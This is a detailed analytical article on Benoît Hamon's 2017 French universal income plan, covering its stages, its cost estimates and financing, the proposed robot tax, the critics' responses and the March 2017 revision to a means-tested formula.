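# Benoît Hamon's universal income plan of 2017: design, cost and revisions

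## What Hamon proposed in the Socialist primary

The *revenu universel d'existence*, or universal income, was the main proposal of Benoît Hamon's 2017 campaign for the French presidency. Hamon promised a monthly state payment that would start at 600 euros, go first to young adults and the poorest, and eventually reach 750 euros for every adult in France. He won the Socialist Party's primary on 29 January 2017, beating the former prime minister Manuel Valls by 58.9% to 41.1%, according to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that promotes basic income.

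Hamon was 49 and came from the left of the party. Milner (2017), in *Universal basic income and a tax on robots*, describes him as a career politician with little experience of high office. He took a junior post in 2012 and became education minister in 2014, but soon lost that job for insubordination. He then became the unofficial leader of the *frondeurs*, the Socialist members of parliament who fought their own government over labour law.

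### The benefits he wanted to change

In early 2017 a single person with no income could claim about 535 euros a month from the RSA (*revenu de solidarité active*), France's minimum income benefit. The amount depended on the household. A couple got one and a half times the single rate, on the reasoning that sharing a home is cheaper than living apart, and a person with no income got nothing if their partner earned enough. Claimants also had to commit to taking steps towards work or social integration, though the economist Guillaume Allègre notes that these duties had always been vague in practice (2017, in *Revenus universels*).

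With few exceptions, people under 25 could not claim the RSA, and some of the public money that supported them went through their parents, as family benefits or tax reductions. Others were entitled to the RSA but never applied. The think tank Institut Montaigne put take-up at 64% in its *Analyse des propositions Benoît Hamon*, which meant that more than a third of those entitled went without. According to Allègre, the usual explanations are that people do not know the benefit exists, find the paperwork too complicated, fear stigma or intrusion, or prefer to manage alone.

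People in low-paid work could claim a second benefit, the *prime d'activité*, which had replaced two older top-ups in 2016 and also went only to those who applied. Low pay in France is usually measured against the SMIC, the minimum wage, which in 2017 was about 1,480 euros a month gross and 1,150 euros net for full-time work. These benefits and housing aid shrink as earnings rise, so a claimant who finds work keeps only part of the wage. IPP (2017), a Paris institute that models public policy, calculated that a single tenant without children lost 38 cents of each extra euro on earnings up to 0.3 times the SMIC, and 67 cents on the next band of earnings.

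### What would count as a basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment that differs from the RSA in three ways. It is universal, so everyone receives the same amount, with no check on income or need. It is individual, so a couple receives exactly twice what a single person does. It is also unconditional, with no duty to work or look for work. Some supporters also require the payment to run from birth to death, as in the French movement for basic income (MFRB) definition that Denis Maillard quotes in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire. Every version of Hamon's plan would have started payments at 18, so none met this requirement.

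Under the version Hamon presented in autumn 2016, every adult citizen would receive 750 euros a month, individually and whatever their income, at a cost he put at 300 billion euros a year. Milner traces the 750-euro figure to a projection published earlier that year by the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank close to the Socialists. Allègre, citing a November article in the newspaper *La Tribune*, quotes Hamon as describing a payment to "all French people from the age of 18".

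### Three stages

By the time of the primary Hamon had broken the plan into steps. In the programme text that Institut Montaigne reproduces, they run as follows:

1. The RSA rises by 10%, to 600 euros, and the state pays it automatically to everyone entitled to it. Everyone aged 18 to 25 also receives the payment, whatever their income.
2. The payment extends to the whole population.
3. The amount eventually reaches 750 euros.

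In the programme text, the first stage begins "from 2017", but BIEN reported that the youth payment would start in 2018. The 10% increase also does not quite match the 600 euros given, since adding 10% to 535 euros gives about 589 euros, and a rise to 600 is about 12%. The last two stages had no firm date. Naharnet's *Hamon Pitches Fresh Ideas to French Socialists*, a news report on the debate of 25 January, dates the payment of 750 euros to all to some time after 2020.

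In the first stage, only the payment to young adults was a basic income. Students and well-paid workers alike would have received 600 euros a month, regardless of their earnings or their parents' means. Institut Montaigne put their number at 5.4 million, assuming an age range of 18 to 24 because the RSA was already available from 25. For everyone older, the first stage offered a somewhat larger RSA, paid without an application but still means-tested. A 30-year-old working full time on the SMIC would have gained nothing from it and would have had to wait for the second stage, which Hamon had left open.

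Hamon planned to leave many of the details to a citizens' conference. It was also unclear which existing benefits he would keep. BIEN understood the 750 euros as an addition to housing, family and other social benefits, and quoted Hamon as saying that the payment should strengthen social protection. Institut Montaigne listed several of the same benefits as ones he was considering abolishing to pay for it.

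The largest uncertainty was whether the second stage would go to everyone. In an interview with *Libération* on 5 January 2017, Hamon did not rule out a means test after the first stage. By Institut Montaigne's account, he said the choice would depend on experiments and on how the youth payment had gone, and he mentioned an income ceiling of 2,000 euros a month. He did not specify whether individual or household income would count, or whether the ceiling applied to wages alone, so Institut Montaigne had to guess. It noted that about 70% of people in France had a standard of living below 2,000 euros a month.

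Observers described the plan in opposite ways in the same week of January. Naharnet reported a payment to all adults "irrespective of income", while Milner, writing two days after the debate, called it a means-tested universal income of 600 euros. Ten researchers, including Thomas Piketty, wrote in *Le Monde* that Hamon had never said he intended to pay 600 euros a month to 50 million adults, and that he had explicitly told *Libération* the system could be means-tested, with varying amounts and a limit at wages of 2,000 euros (Piketty (2017), in *For a credible and bold basic income*). They were right about the interview, but their first claim is hard to reconcile with a programme that promised to extend the payment to the whole population, or with the autumn version, which would have paid every adult at a higher rate.

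The *Libération* remark shows that Hamon had publicly raised the possibility of a ceiling more than two weeks before the first round of the primary. The March 2017 version, in which the payment shrank as earnings rose, still looked like a retreat to some supporters, as the title of BIEN's *Benoît Hamon dilutes basic income proposal* (2017) suggests.

An income ceiling can also make little difference to people's incomes. Allègre points out that a universal payment has to be funded, and that funding it through an income tax can leave people with exactly the same income as a means-tested benefit would. If a benefit of 600 euros shrinks by 32 cents for every euro earned, the rate in Allègre's example, a single person earning 1,000 euros keeps 280 euros of it and ends up with 1,280. If the same person instead receives the full 600 euros and pays 32% tax on the wage, the total is again 1,280 euros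 (1,000 minus 320 plus 600). The means-tested benefit runs out at a wage of 1,875 euros, and above that point the two systems differ only in which taxes the better-off pay. According to Allègre, the universal payment also ensures that nobody misses out by failing to claim and nobody has to pay back money received in error. An automatic means-tested benefit would have some of these advantages too.

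### Hamon's reasons

Poverty came first, and Hamon tied it to the problem of people who do not claim. An automatic payment, he said in the remarks that Allègre quotes, would eradicate poverty "much more surely", because it did not depend on a poor person making an application. His second concern was the young. Youth, he wrote, should no longer be "synonymous with insecurity", and he cited an unemployment rate of 24% among people aged 15 to 24. (That rate is a share of the young people who work or are looking for work. As a share of the whole age group it is much lower.)

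Other reasons concerned work. He wanted the law to recognise burnout as an occupational disease and said that 20% of French people felt close to it. He thought an income that did not depend on a job would let people turn down work that damaged their health, and would give some recognition to useful unpaid activity. In an article for *Les Echos* that BIEN translated, he wrote that a person's value and right to dignity should not depend on what they contribute to GDP.

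Hamon's last reason, technology, drew the most attention. According to his website, Europe had already lost 7.6 million jobs to new technologies between 2000 and 2010, and France could lose up to 3 million more by 2025. But in *Le Monde* on 4 January he also called the digital revolution an "amazing opportunity" to "work less and live better", in BIEN's translation.

The figure of 3 million very probably comes from *Les classes moyennes face à la transformation digitale* (2014), a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger, which gives the same number for the same year. The study also found that 42% of French jobs had a high probability of automation. La Fabrique de l'industrie's *Comprendre les termes du débat numérique et emploi* (2017) explains that Roland Berger borrowed its method from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, while more recent work by the COE, a French advisory council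 on employment, arrived at 10%. Different methods explain the gap. La Fabrique de l'industrie also urged great caution about calling jobs "threatened", because nearly half of all jobs might change considerably in content without disappearing.

More people were in work in France in 2025 than in 2014, so the country did not suffer a net loss of anything like 3 million jobs. This does not quite refute Roland Berger, whose number covered jobs that digital technology might destroy but left out those that would appear in the meantime, which La Fabrique de l'industrie called the great unknown. It does count against Hamon's use of the number, because whether there is enough work to go round depends on net employment, which rose. The arguments from poverty, youth and burnout do not depend on the forecast.

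### The dispute over work

Maillard summed up the choice between Valls and Hamon as "Work for all or universal income?" Valls had shown interest in a universal income as prime minister but then turned against it. In the primary he instead offered a means-tested "decent income" of 800 euros for the worst-off only. "We should encourage work," he told Hamon in the debate of 25 January. A week earlier he had said that the left could not be associated "with the idea that we give everybody the same" (DW, *Hamon takes Socialist stance to win debate*, 2017).

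Many to the left of Valls had doubts as well. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017), who support a basic income, report in *Les clés d'un nouveau modèle social* that the economist Jean-Marie Harribey, a former co-president of the campaign group Attac France, feared a society split between those with jobs and those without. Anne Eydoux, whose work Allègre summarises, argued that people of working age want a decent job, and that a universal income should not become an excuse for giving up the right to employment that the French constitution guarantees. She also thought the payment might act as a wage for staying at home for women, who still do most of the unpaid care. Initiative communiste's *Revenu Universel* called the idea ultra-liberal and a threat to social security and wages.

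Guillaume Duval, an economic journalist, rejected the end-of-work argument for a universal income. If paid human work vanished, he wrote in LDH's *Faut-il mettre en place un revenu de base* (2017), there would be no monetary wealth left to tax and share out. But he saw merit in a universal payment because it would spare the poor some of the stigma and bureaucratic control that come with means-tested help.

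Hamon denied that he was giving up on work. "The universal income creates work," he said in the debate of 19 January, because it lets employees shorten their working day. It would do so through work-sharing. Someone on the net SMIC who goes from five days a week to four loses about 230 euros a month, which a payment of 600 or 750 euros more than covers, and the employer may hire someone else for the fifth day. After winning the primary, Hamon called the payment a tool that would let people choose their work "and not suffer from it".

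The plan itself weakened this answer, because employees over 25 would have received nothing new in the first stage, so any work-sharing from the payment had to wait for the second. The amounts were also modest, with 600 euros about half the net SMIC and even 750 euros well below the poverty line, which Allègre puts at around 1,000 euros. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang wanted 1,100 to 1,200 euros, arguing that nobody can refuse a bad job on less. It seems unlikely that 600 euros a month would have led many people to stop working altogether, the outcome Valls feared. It was also too little for many people to leave a job that was making them ill.

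### The RSA since then

The RSA now exceeds the 600 euros that Hamon promised, without any change of policy, because it rises each April in line with prices. Since 1 April 2026 a single person can receive 651.69 euros a month, according to Enim's *Revenu de solidarité active* (2026). The RSA has not risen relative to wages. In 2017 it was about 47% of the net minimum wage (SMIC), and Hamon's 600 euros would have raised that to 52%. In April 2025 it was 45%, based on the amounts in La finance pour tous' *Les minima sociaux en 2025* (2025). Applicants also still had to be over 25 as a condition of the benefit in the year to March 2025, according to MSA Auvergne's leaflet *Le Revenu de Solidarité Active*.

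Automatic payment has come somewhat closer. Allègre described it in 2017 as the alternative to a universal income for reaching people who do not claim benefits, and Emmanuel Macron included it in his programme. Since March 2025, the quarterly declarations of the 6.4 million recipients of the RSA and the prime d'activité have come with their income already filled in. In July 2026 the national family benefits fund extended this to first claims by applicants who already receive another of its benefits (Cnaf's *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026)). These applicants must still apply, then check and confirm the figures. People who never apply, whom Hamon wanted automatic payment to reach, still receive nothing.

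## What 750 euros for every adult would have cost, and how it was to be financed

Hamon put the cost of the full 750-euro monthly payment at 300 billion euros a year, more than 13% of French GDP, according to Europe 1's *The program of Benoît Hamon is it unrealistic ?* (2017). But France had 51.6 million residents aged 18 or over in 2015, and paying each of them 9,000 euros a year would cost 464 billion euros, or 21% of GDP. Institut Montaigne reached that total in the last step of its costing, which worked through Hamon's three stages in turn.

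### The first stage

France spent 10.5 billion euros on the basic RSA in 2015, when the rate for a single person was 514 euros. Institut Montaigne calculated that raising it to 600 euros would have added 1.7 billion if the number of claimants had stayed the same.

The cost of automatic payment was harder to estimate. With take-up at 64%, reaching everyone entitled would have added 6.9 billion euros. This was an upper limit, because people entitled to larger amounts are more likely to claim. The Institut therefore used the 75% take-up rate among those entitled to the most, and estimated the added cost at 4.1 billion euros (12.2 billion divided by 0.75 is 16.3 billion, an increase of 4.1 billion).

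Most of the money in the first stage would have gone to young adults. Paying 7,200 euros a year to 5.4 million people aged 18 to 24 would have cost 38.9 billion euros, bringing the stage's total to 44.7 billion. The state could have reduced that total by 6.8 billion, to 37.9 billion, by ending the benefits and tax reductions that parents receive for adult children, but Hamon had not proposed this. The French Treasury had estimated that opening the means-tested RSA to under-25s would cost 6.6 billion, so roughly 30 billion of the first stage came from Hamon's decision to pay young adults whatever their income.

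### The payment to every adult

Paying every adult 600 euros a month would have cost 372 billion euros a year, and paying 750 euros would have cost 464 billion. Institut Montaigne assumed that 70% of adults would qualify under the 2,000-euro income ceiling Hamon had mentioned, which would have reduced the cost to 260 billion for a payment of 600 euros and 325 billion for 750 euros. These lower estimates assume that everyone below the ceiling would receive the full amount and would lose all of it if their income rose just above the ceiling. Gradually reducing the payment as income approached the ceiling would have cost less.

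Other eligibility rules change the total as much as the ceiling does. Excluding people aged 65 and over and people receiving unemployment insurance would have cut the cost from 464 billion euros to 332 billion. The Fondation Jean-Jaurès estimated the cost of its own 750-euro scheme, which also paid smaller amounts for children, at 504 billion. It proposed to fund this without new taxes by using all existing spending on social protection, including pensions. Attac objected that this would mean deep cuts to pensions. Hamon did not include pensions in his own list of funding sources.

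### Gross and net cost

All these figures are gross costs, meaning the total paid out. To get from gross to net cost, Institut Montaigne subtracted the benefits that the payment might replace and also the extra tax that Hamon hoped to collect. It did this in three versions:

- The smallest savings came to 41 billion euros, from replacing the RSA, a benefit for the long-term unemployed, the prime d'activité and housing aid, and from taxing spouses separately. The net cost was 424 billion.
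- The middle version added 45 billion from closing tax reliefs and 30 billion from halving tax evasion. Savings rose to 116 billion and the net cost fell to 349 billion.
- The largest savings, 159 billion, also required the end of family benefits and of the tax reduction for parents. The net cost was then 305 billion.

Hamon's 300 billion euros is thus close to the version with the largest savings. Readers could take the document to mean the opposite, because it describes his figure as close to the "minimalist" financing scenario, which has a net cost of 424 billion.

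With the income ceiling, the Institut put the net cost at 213 to 297 billion euros, which is 70% of its range without a ceiling. This looks too high, because abolishing the RSA or closing a tax relief saves the same amount whether or not better-off people receive the universal income. Subtracting the full savings from the gross cost of 325 billion gives about 166 to 284 billion.

The costing also made no allowance for people working more or less once they had the payment. It left out administrative savings, which two think tanks had estimated at 10 billion euros. The central government could not make some of the savings itself, because the *départements*, France's county-level authorities, paid for the RSA, and talks on transferring it to the state had failed in June 2016.

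### Hamon's list of autumn 2016

Hamon had named his funding sources months before the primary. The table compares his figures with those Institut Montaigne used in its version with the largest savings. All amounts are in billions of euros a year.

| Source of money | Hamon | Institut Montaigne |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum benefits | 23 | 17 |
| Housing aid | 18 | 18 |
| Family benefits | 53 | 44 |
| Individualised income tax | 24 | 5.5 |
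| Tax reliefs | 84 | 45 |
| Tax evasion and avoidance | 80 | 30 |
| Wealth and digital taxes | no figure | not counted |
| Total | 282 | about 159 |

Individualisation means taxing spouses separately. The tax office adds up the incomes of a married couple or civil partners, halves the total and applies the tax bands to each half, which lowers the bill for 60% of such couples. Hamon expected 24 billion euros from ending this. Institut Montaigne found estimates of 5.5 to 6 billion, and reached 19 billion only by also abolishing the *quotient familial*, the tax reduction for parents. But it suspected that Hamon's 53 billion for family benefits already included that reduction, because the benefits themselves came to only 32 billion. If both of Hamon's figures included it, he counted the same money twice. The Constitutional Council might also have struck down a tax that took no account of family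 responsibilities.

Hamon said he would abolish tax reliefs that were "unfair and ineffective", but did not name them. All French tax reliefs together were worth about 90 billion euros, so raising his 84 billion this way would have meant abolishing nearly all of them. Of the 451 reliefs, 14 accounted for half the money, including a large tax credit for employers, another for research and a deduction for pensioners. The Institut reached its figure of 45 billion by assuming that the state would keep those 14 and abolish the rest, which would already have been drastic. By its account, successive governments had struggled for at least 20 years to make more than marginal cuts.

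Tax evasion was the least certain item in the financing. In 2012 a Senate inquiry had put its annual cost at 60 billion euros, and called that a low estimate. Hamon's 80 billion was a third more than this estimate of the total loss. He later cut the target to 11 billion, according to Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017), a summary of his presidential programme.

Hamon put no figure on the remaining taxes. He wanted to merge the property tax and the existing wealth tax into a single progressive tax on wealth, but Europe 1 could not say how much it would raise. For digital companies, he gave the example of Google, from which the French authorities were claiming 1.6 billion euros in back taxes. That was a one-off sum, equal to about half a percent of the 300 billion he needed every year.

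### Merged benefits or separate ones

Sources disagree about the benefits in the first three rows of the table, worth 94 billion euros by Hamon's figures. BIEN understood that they would continue alongside the universal income. Europe 1 reported that Hamon, in his column in *Les Echos*, planned "with caution" a targeted merger of these benefits with the universal income, and Attac also listed them as sources of funding.

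A merger seems more likely, because with the three benefits included, Hamon's list comes to 282 billion euros, and the wealth and digital taxes would have had to raise only another 18 billion to reach 300. Without the benefits, the list comes to 188 billion and leaves a gap of 112 billion, far more than those two taxes could plausibly have raised. But a "targeted" merger suggests that some benefits would have survived, in which case Hamon could not have counted the full 94 billion from the three.

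The difference mattered to people on low incomes because, as Attac noted, 750 euros was almost what a single person could already get from the RSA and housing aid combined. If the payment had replaced both, that person would have gained almost nothing from the final stage. Couples would have done better, since each partner would have received the full amount. Disabled adults would have lost money if the merger had included their benefit, which was about 810 euros a month. The OFCE, an economic research institute that Attac cites, thought that a universal income replacing existing benefits would have to pay at least 785 euros per adult to avoid leaving people worse off, and more to disabled and older people.

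The list also shows that 300 billion euros was the wrong target. Hamon counted the merged benefits and new taxes as ways of paying the 300 billion, so he was treating it as a gross cost. Its closeness to the net cost of 305 billion is a coincidence. As a gross cost it is much too low, since 300 billion shared among 51.6 million adults comes to about 484 euros a month, less than the RSA for a single person. Even if every item had raised what he hoped, the total of 282 billion would have left 182 billion of the 464 billion gross cost unfunded. That total would have come much closer to covering the 325 billion cost of a payment with a ceiling of 2,000 euros.

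### The robot tax

Hamon also wanted to tax the wealth that machines create. In the proposal that Renaissance Numérique (2022) reproduces, he argued that when a machine replaces a worker, most of the gain goes to shareholders. He suggested charging social contributions on that wealth and using the money first for measures such as the universal income.

Employers in France pay social contributions mainly on wages, so a company that replaces cashiers with ticket machines pays less. To prevent this, Hamon proposed applying contributions to all value added, Europe 1 reported. Value added is roughly a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. For example, a company with value added of 1 million euros and a wage bill of 600,000 euros would owe 180,000 euros if contributions were 30% of wages. If machines halved its wage bill and its value added stayed the same, it would owe only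 90,000 euros. A contribution of 18% on value added would bring in 180,000 euros in both cases.

A tax like this needs no definition of a robot, because companies already work out their value added for tax purposes. Economists could have estimated the yield if Hamon had set a rate and said whether the tax would replace existing contributions or be added to them, but he did neither. The tax would have fallen on every company with high profits or a lot of equipment, including those that had never replaced a worker with a machine.

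A tax aimed only at machines that replace people is much harder to cost. Europe 1 thought it impossible, because it would mean working out, company by company, how much human labour machines had replaced. Institut Montaigne left the tax out of its later summary because Hamon had not specified how to calculate it, and because his exemption for companies with growing workforces would have excluded many of the companies he was aiming at.

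A bill later tabled in the Assemblée nationale proposed a similar levy on automation and faced the same difficulty. It would base the charge on the number of jobs lost to automation, which companies would declare each year. If the data were too poor, it would use the value added by automated systems or, failing that, flat rates for each sector.

Critics also objected to the principle of a robot tax. Fondation Concorde (2017), a think tank hostile to Hamon's programme, called the reasoning absurd. The left-wing group Attac regarded robot taxes in general as simply a tax on investment. Hamon could not count on any particular sum from the tax.

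### Valls's attack and Muet's reply

Valls attacked Hamon mainly over the cost of the universal income. On the evening of the first round, 22 January, he put it at 350 to 400 billion euros a year and told voters that they had to choose between a credible left and promises that nobody could keep or pay for. He had earlier dismissed such promises as "mirages that evaporate in an instant", according to DW's *Valls faces Hamon in Socialist primary* (2017).

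Valls's figure was reasonable for the final stage, since it lies below the gross cost of 464 billion euros and within the range of net costs from 305 to 424 billion. Europe 1 agreed that the payment looked impossible to fund as it stood, even with the new taxes, though it found the cost of most of Hamon's other measurable proposals reasonable. But Valls was attacking a stage with no firm date. The stage Hamon had scheduled would have cost about a tenth as much. That was still a large sum, at 45 billion a year, and Hamon had not said which taxes would fund it.

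Pierre-Alain Muet, a Socialist member of parliament and vice-president of its finance committee, questioned whether cost estimates of hundreds of billions of euros were meaningful. In *Le revenu universel, socle d'une refondation de la protection sociale* (2017), he pointed out that France was about to start deducting income tax from wages. For people above a certain income, the universal payment would be subtracted from the tax they owed, so the state would not have to pay the money out and collect it again.

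For example, if three adults earn nothing, 1,600 euros and 4,400 euros a month, a flat tax of 37.5% on their earnings raises exactly the 2,250 euros needed to pay each of them 750 euros.

| Monthly earnings | Payment | Tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0 | +750 |
| 1,600 | 750 | 600 | +150 |
| 4,400 | 750 | 1,650 | −900 |

If the tax office sets each person's payment against their tax, only 900 euros has to be transferred instead of 2,250. Muet was right that much of the gross cost is money going back to the people who paid it. But either way, the highest earner ends up with 3,500 euros instead of 4,400, and everyone above the break-even point of 2,000 euros a month pays more than they get back.

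The tax rate in the example is also close to what France would have needed. The CSG, a tax on nearly all kinds of income, had a base of 1,249 billion euros in 2013. Raising 464 billion from it would have meant adding about 37 percentage points to a rate of around 8%. Even with the largest savings in the Institut Montaigne costing, the increase would have been about 24 points. Netting does not change these rates, and people decide whether to work an extra day partly by how much of the pay they keep.

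Muet himself was defending a much smaller plan, a payment of 600 euros that would shrink as earnings rose. He put its net cost at about 35 billion euros. In the example, the highest earner's extra tax pays for everyone else's gain. Under Muet's version, people earning more than 1.9 times the SMIC would have paid the same income tax as before, so the 35 billion had to come from somewhere else.

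## How the plan changed between January and March 2017

Hamon presented the smaller plan on television on 9 March 2017, and Muet defended it in writing the next day. Less than six weeks earlier, Hamon had won the primary with a plan to pay all young adults first and everyone else later. Much of the new design had already appeared in *Le Monde* on 25 January, in an article that Hamon did not sign.

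### The economists' article

Hamon led Valls by five points after the first round of the primary. In their final debate on 25 January, they disagreed sharply over the universal income. Milner thought Valls managed to shift attention from Hamon's questions about the future of work to how taxes would fund the plan.

The *Le Monde* article came out the same day. Its ten signatories included Piketty, the economist Julia Cagé and the sociologist Dominique Méda. They dismissed estimates of 300 or 400 billion euros as meaningless, arguing that Hamon had never said he intended to pay 600 euros a month to 50 million adults. They saw little sense in paying 600 euros to someone earning 2,000 or 5,000 euros and then taking it back in tax.

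The claim is only literally true of the autumn 2016 version, since Hamon had then proposed 750 euros for every adult, not 600, and the figure of 300 billion was his own. The January programme implied a period when everyone would receive 600 euros, because it extended the payment to the whole population before raising the amount. BIEN also doubted that the ten had described the plan accurately, and the *Libération* interview supports them only in part.

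The ten wanted a supplement on the payslip. In their example, an employee on the SMIC has a gross salary of 1,460 euros, pays 310 euros in social contributions and takes home 1,150. The employee can then apply for the prime d'activité and, several months later, receive about 130 euros a month. The ten called this absurd. If the state deducted 130 euros less, take-home pay would rise to 1,280 euros at once, and they thought it could reach 1,400 by the end of the five-year presidential term.

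The switch was said to cost the state about the same as before, which seems optimistic. Employees who already claimed the prime d'activité would gain only convenience in the first year, but those who did not would gain the full 130 euros. Muet reports that about 40% of those entitled to the prime did not claim it.

The ten supported a basic income from the start of the term for people aged 18 to 25, but expected commitments on study and career plans in return. They left open the age at which parents' income would stop counting. Their model was Denmark, where, by their account, everyone can draw sixty months of income from the age of 18 to pay for education or training.

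Readers asked how a payslip supplement could be universal, and Piketty answered on 30 January in a blog post whose title BIEN translates as "Is our universal income really universal?" He proposed a mixed system in which public agencies would pay people who had no job, worked very few hours or had several small employers, while people in steady jobs would receive the money through their payslips. He preferred the payslip where it was feasible because it tied the payment to the idea of a fair wage. Nicole Teke of the MFRB objected that this would create a two-tier system and divide the labour market further. BIEN concluded that Piketty had endorsed only automatic payment, a minor part of basic income.

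Piketty's mixed system might well have met a legal objection too, that it treated employees and non-employees unequally. The Constitutional Council had rejected an earlier measure for that reason. Muet and the former prime minister Jean-Marc Ayrault had persuaded the Assemblée nationale to replace the prime d'activité, for employees only, with an automatic cut in the CSG on pay up to 1.3 times the SMIC. Other workers would have kept receiving the benefit.

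### From the nomination to television

After Hamon's nomination on 29 January, his campaign adopted the economists' approach. In *Une proposition politiquement soutenable*, the political theorist Sabaté attributes the new version of the plan to Cagé and Piketty. Cagé was Hamon's economic adviser by March.

The campaign estimated that the first stage would cost 35 billion euros and reach 19 million people. Both figures appear in AMD 35's *Le revenu universel* (2017), a discussion note by a readers' group of the monthly *Le Monde diplomatique*. The 19 million were current RSA recipients, students, the self-employed and employees earning up to 1.9 times the SMIC. A citizens' conference would then decide how to fund the payment and extend it to everyone. Ten billion euros would come from the CICE, a tax credit for employers, and a related package of business tax relief.

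The note also describes a payment of 600 euros to all 18 to 25-year-olds, which is inconsistent with the cost of 35 billion euros. Institut Montaigne estimated that paying this sum to every young adult would alone have cost 38.9 billion euros. The 35 billion figure makes sense only if the payment to young adults also shrank as they earned more, which is what Hamon announced in March.

The newspaper *Ouest-France* reported on 7 March that Hamon was revising the plan. Two days later, on the France 2 programme *L'Émission politique*, he said that everyone with a net salary of up to 1.9 times the SMIC would receive extra income, rising to 600 euros "for those who have nothing". He added that a student working one day in five would gain 500 euros (BIEN translated his remarks).

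### The March formula

Madec and Timbeau, two economists at the OFCE, wrote the rule for a single adult as a formula:

payment = 600 − 0.274 × gross monthly resources

The table applies it to someone whose only resources are wages, using a full-time SMIC of 1,480 euros gross and 1,152 net. All amounts are in euros a month.

| Work | Gross pay | Net pay | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
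| One day in five on the SMIC | 296 | 230 | 519 | 749 |
| Half-time on the SMIC | 740 | 576 | 397 | 973 |
| Full-time on the SMIC | 1,480 | 1,152 | 194 | 1,346 |
| 1.9 times the SMIC | 2,812 | 2,189 | 0 | 2,189 |

The full-time row matches Muet's figures, in which the net SMIC rises from 1,150 to 1,350 euros. It also matches the campaign's examples, in which a student working one day a week ends up with 749 euros and someone on half the SMIC with 973.

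These totals slightly overstate what people would have gained, because they leave out benefits that people could already claim. The universal income would have replaced both the RSA and the prime d'activité. A single person on the SMIC who already received 130 euros from the prime would therefore have gained about 65 euros a month, as would someone with no income who was already on the RSA. Couples could gain much more. Muet complained that two people on the SMIC who each received the prime lost it if they married. Under the formula, they would have received about 390 euros between them.

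The payment falls to zero at 2,190 euros gross (600 divided by 0.274), or roughly 1.5 times the SMIC. Above that point the formula gives a negative number, which works as a tax. In Muet's description, a single line on the payslip would show the universal income minus income tax. At 2,500 euros gross, the formula gives a charge of 85 euros. If that charge is lower than the person's existing income tax, they gain the difference. At about 2,800 euros gross, or 1.9 times the SMIC, the charge equals the existing tax and the gain is zero. Anyone earning more would have stayed under the old tax rules.

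Gross and net figures are easy to confuse here because 1.9 times the SMIC is about 2,190 euros net (2,812 euros gross), and the payment reaches zero at a gross wage of 2,190 euros. The limit of 2,200 euros in Hamon's final programme is a net figure. The 27.4% rate applies to gross pay, so a worker on the SMIC lost about 35 cents of the payment for each euro of take-home pay.

According to Madec and Timbeau, married couples could choose to file their taxes jointly or separately. If they filed separately, a spouse without earnings could receive the full 600 euros even if their partner was well paid, but the couple would lose the tax advantage of filing jointly. Under the RSA, that spouse would have received nothing.

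### Who gained and who lost compared with January

The revision made the first stage less generous to young people with jobs and more generous to low-paid workers over 25. This is what a single adult would have received in euros a month, leaving aside the prime d'activité:

| Single adult | January plan, first stage | March plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, no earnings | 600 | 600 |
| Aged 22, full-time on the SMIC | 600 | 194 |
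| Aged 22, earning 3,000 gross | 600 | 0 |
| Aged 30, no earnings | 600 | 600 |
| Aged 30, full-time on the SMIC | 0 | 194 |
| Aged 30, earning 3,000 gross | 0 | 0 |

The March plan made the youth payment means-tested, but the test still ignored the wealth of the young person's family. People over 18 had to leave their parents' tax return to receive the money, and the formula then counted only their own resources. A student with no job would have received 600 euros even if their family was rich.

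For the 30-year-old on the SMIC, the March plan brought forward a payment that the January plan had left to its undated second stage. It also gave some substance to Hamon's argument about work-sharing, because someone who went from five days to four would have had about 1,197 euros a month, more than the old full-time wage of 1,152. This was still less than the roughly 1,280 euros that a full-time worker claiming the prime d'activité already had.

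Pensioners would have received nothing from the first stage. AMD 35's summary of the plan nevertheless lists their purchasing power among the things the universal income would strengthen. Hamon separately promised to raise the minimum old-age benefit by 10%.

### What the final programme kept

Hamon kept the promise of 750 euros for everyone in his presidential programme. In *Mon projet*, an edition in plain French, Hamon (2017) compared the universal income to social security, which had also taken years to build. The payment would start with young people and people on low incomes. After an evaluation, it would be extended "little by little" to all French people, including pensioners, and the amount would rise to 750 euros.

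Hamon set 2018 as the starting date for the first stage but gave no dates for the rest. He promised to call a "social conference" to schedule the later steps. In France that term usually means talks with unions and employers. AMD 35 quotes one of Hamon's advisers, Julien Dourgnon, who defended a policy of small steps because the unions opposed the idea of a universal income and "we do not have the social forces to do better".

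### A retreat or a first stage

The MFRB, an association with about 800 members in 2018 (MFRB, 2018), accepted that the March plan would improve on the RSA, since the payment would be automatic, higher and open to people under 25. But Teke said that a basic income had to be "universal, individual and unconditional", and the first stage was not. She regretted that Hamon had concentrated on the first stage and wanted the second to follow within the same five-year term.

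The Greens (EELV), whose candidate had withdrawn in Hamon's favour, took a similar position at a meeting on 11 and 12 March. Their motion, *Pour un revenu d’existence, outil de la mutation écologiste et solidaire* (2017), passed by 61 votes to 1. It adopted the MFRB's definition and rejected any version that merely combined existing benefits and extended them to the young. The Greens also said that not everyone in Hamon's own team agreed with a basic income. In an article that AMD 35 summarises, the journalist Mona Chollet more bluntly compared the schemes then on offer, including Hamon's, to promising people the moon and proposing to drive them there in a 2CV, a small, slow Citroën.

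Hamon's side did not accept that he had given anything up. Muet called the March plan a "first step" towards a new system of social protection. Hamon said the earlier discussion had covered only gross funding, even though the universal income "also yields money". Cagé argued that the deficit might rise at first but would soon fall as the payment boosted the economy.

This defence has some merit. The plan had always had stages, and the means test for people over 25 was not new. Some observers had expected the revision. In an analysis on 23 January, which French Fresh News (2017) reposted in English, Europe 1 noted that Hamon was being deliberately vague, leaving himself room to trim the plan later.

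The youth payment is the exception, because Hamon had promised it to young people "whatever their resources" and set a date, then withdrew that promise. The January wording was already clear, so this was more than a clarification. The second stage had no firm date in January either, so only the emphasis changed. Dourgnon's remark also suggests that the campaign chose small steps because it lacked allies for larger ones.

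### The vote and what Hamon said afterwards

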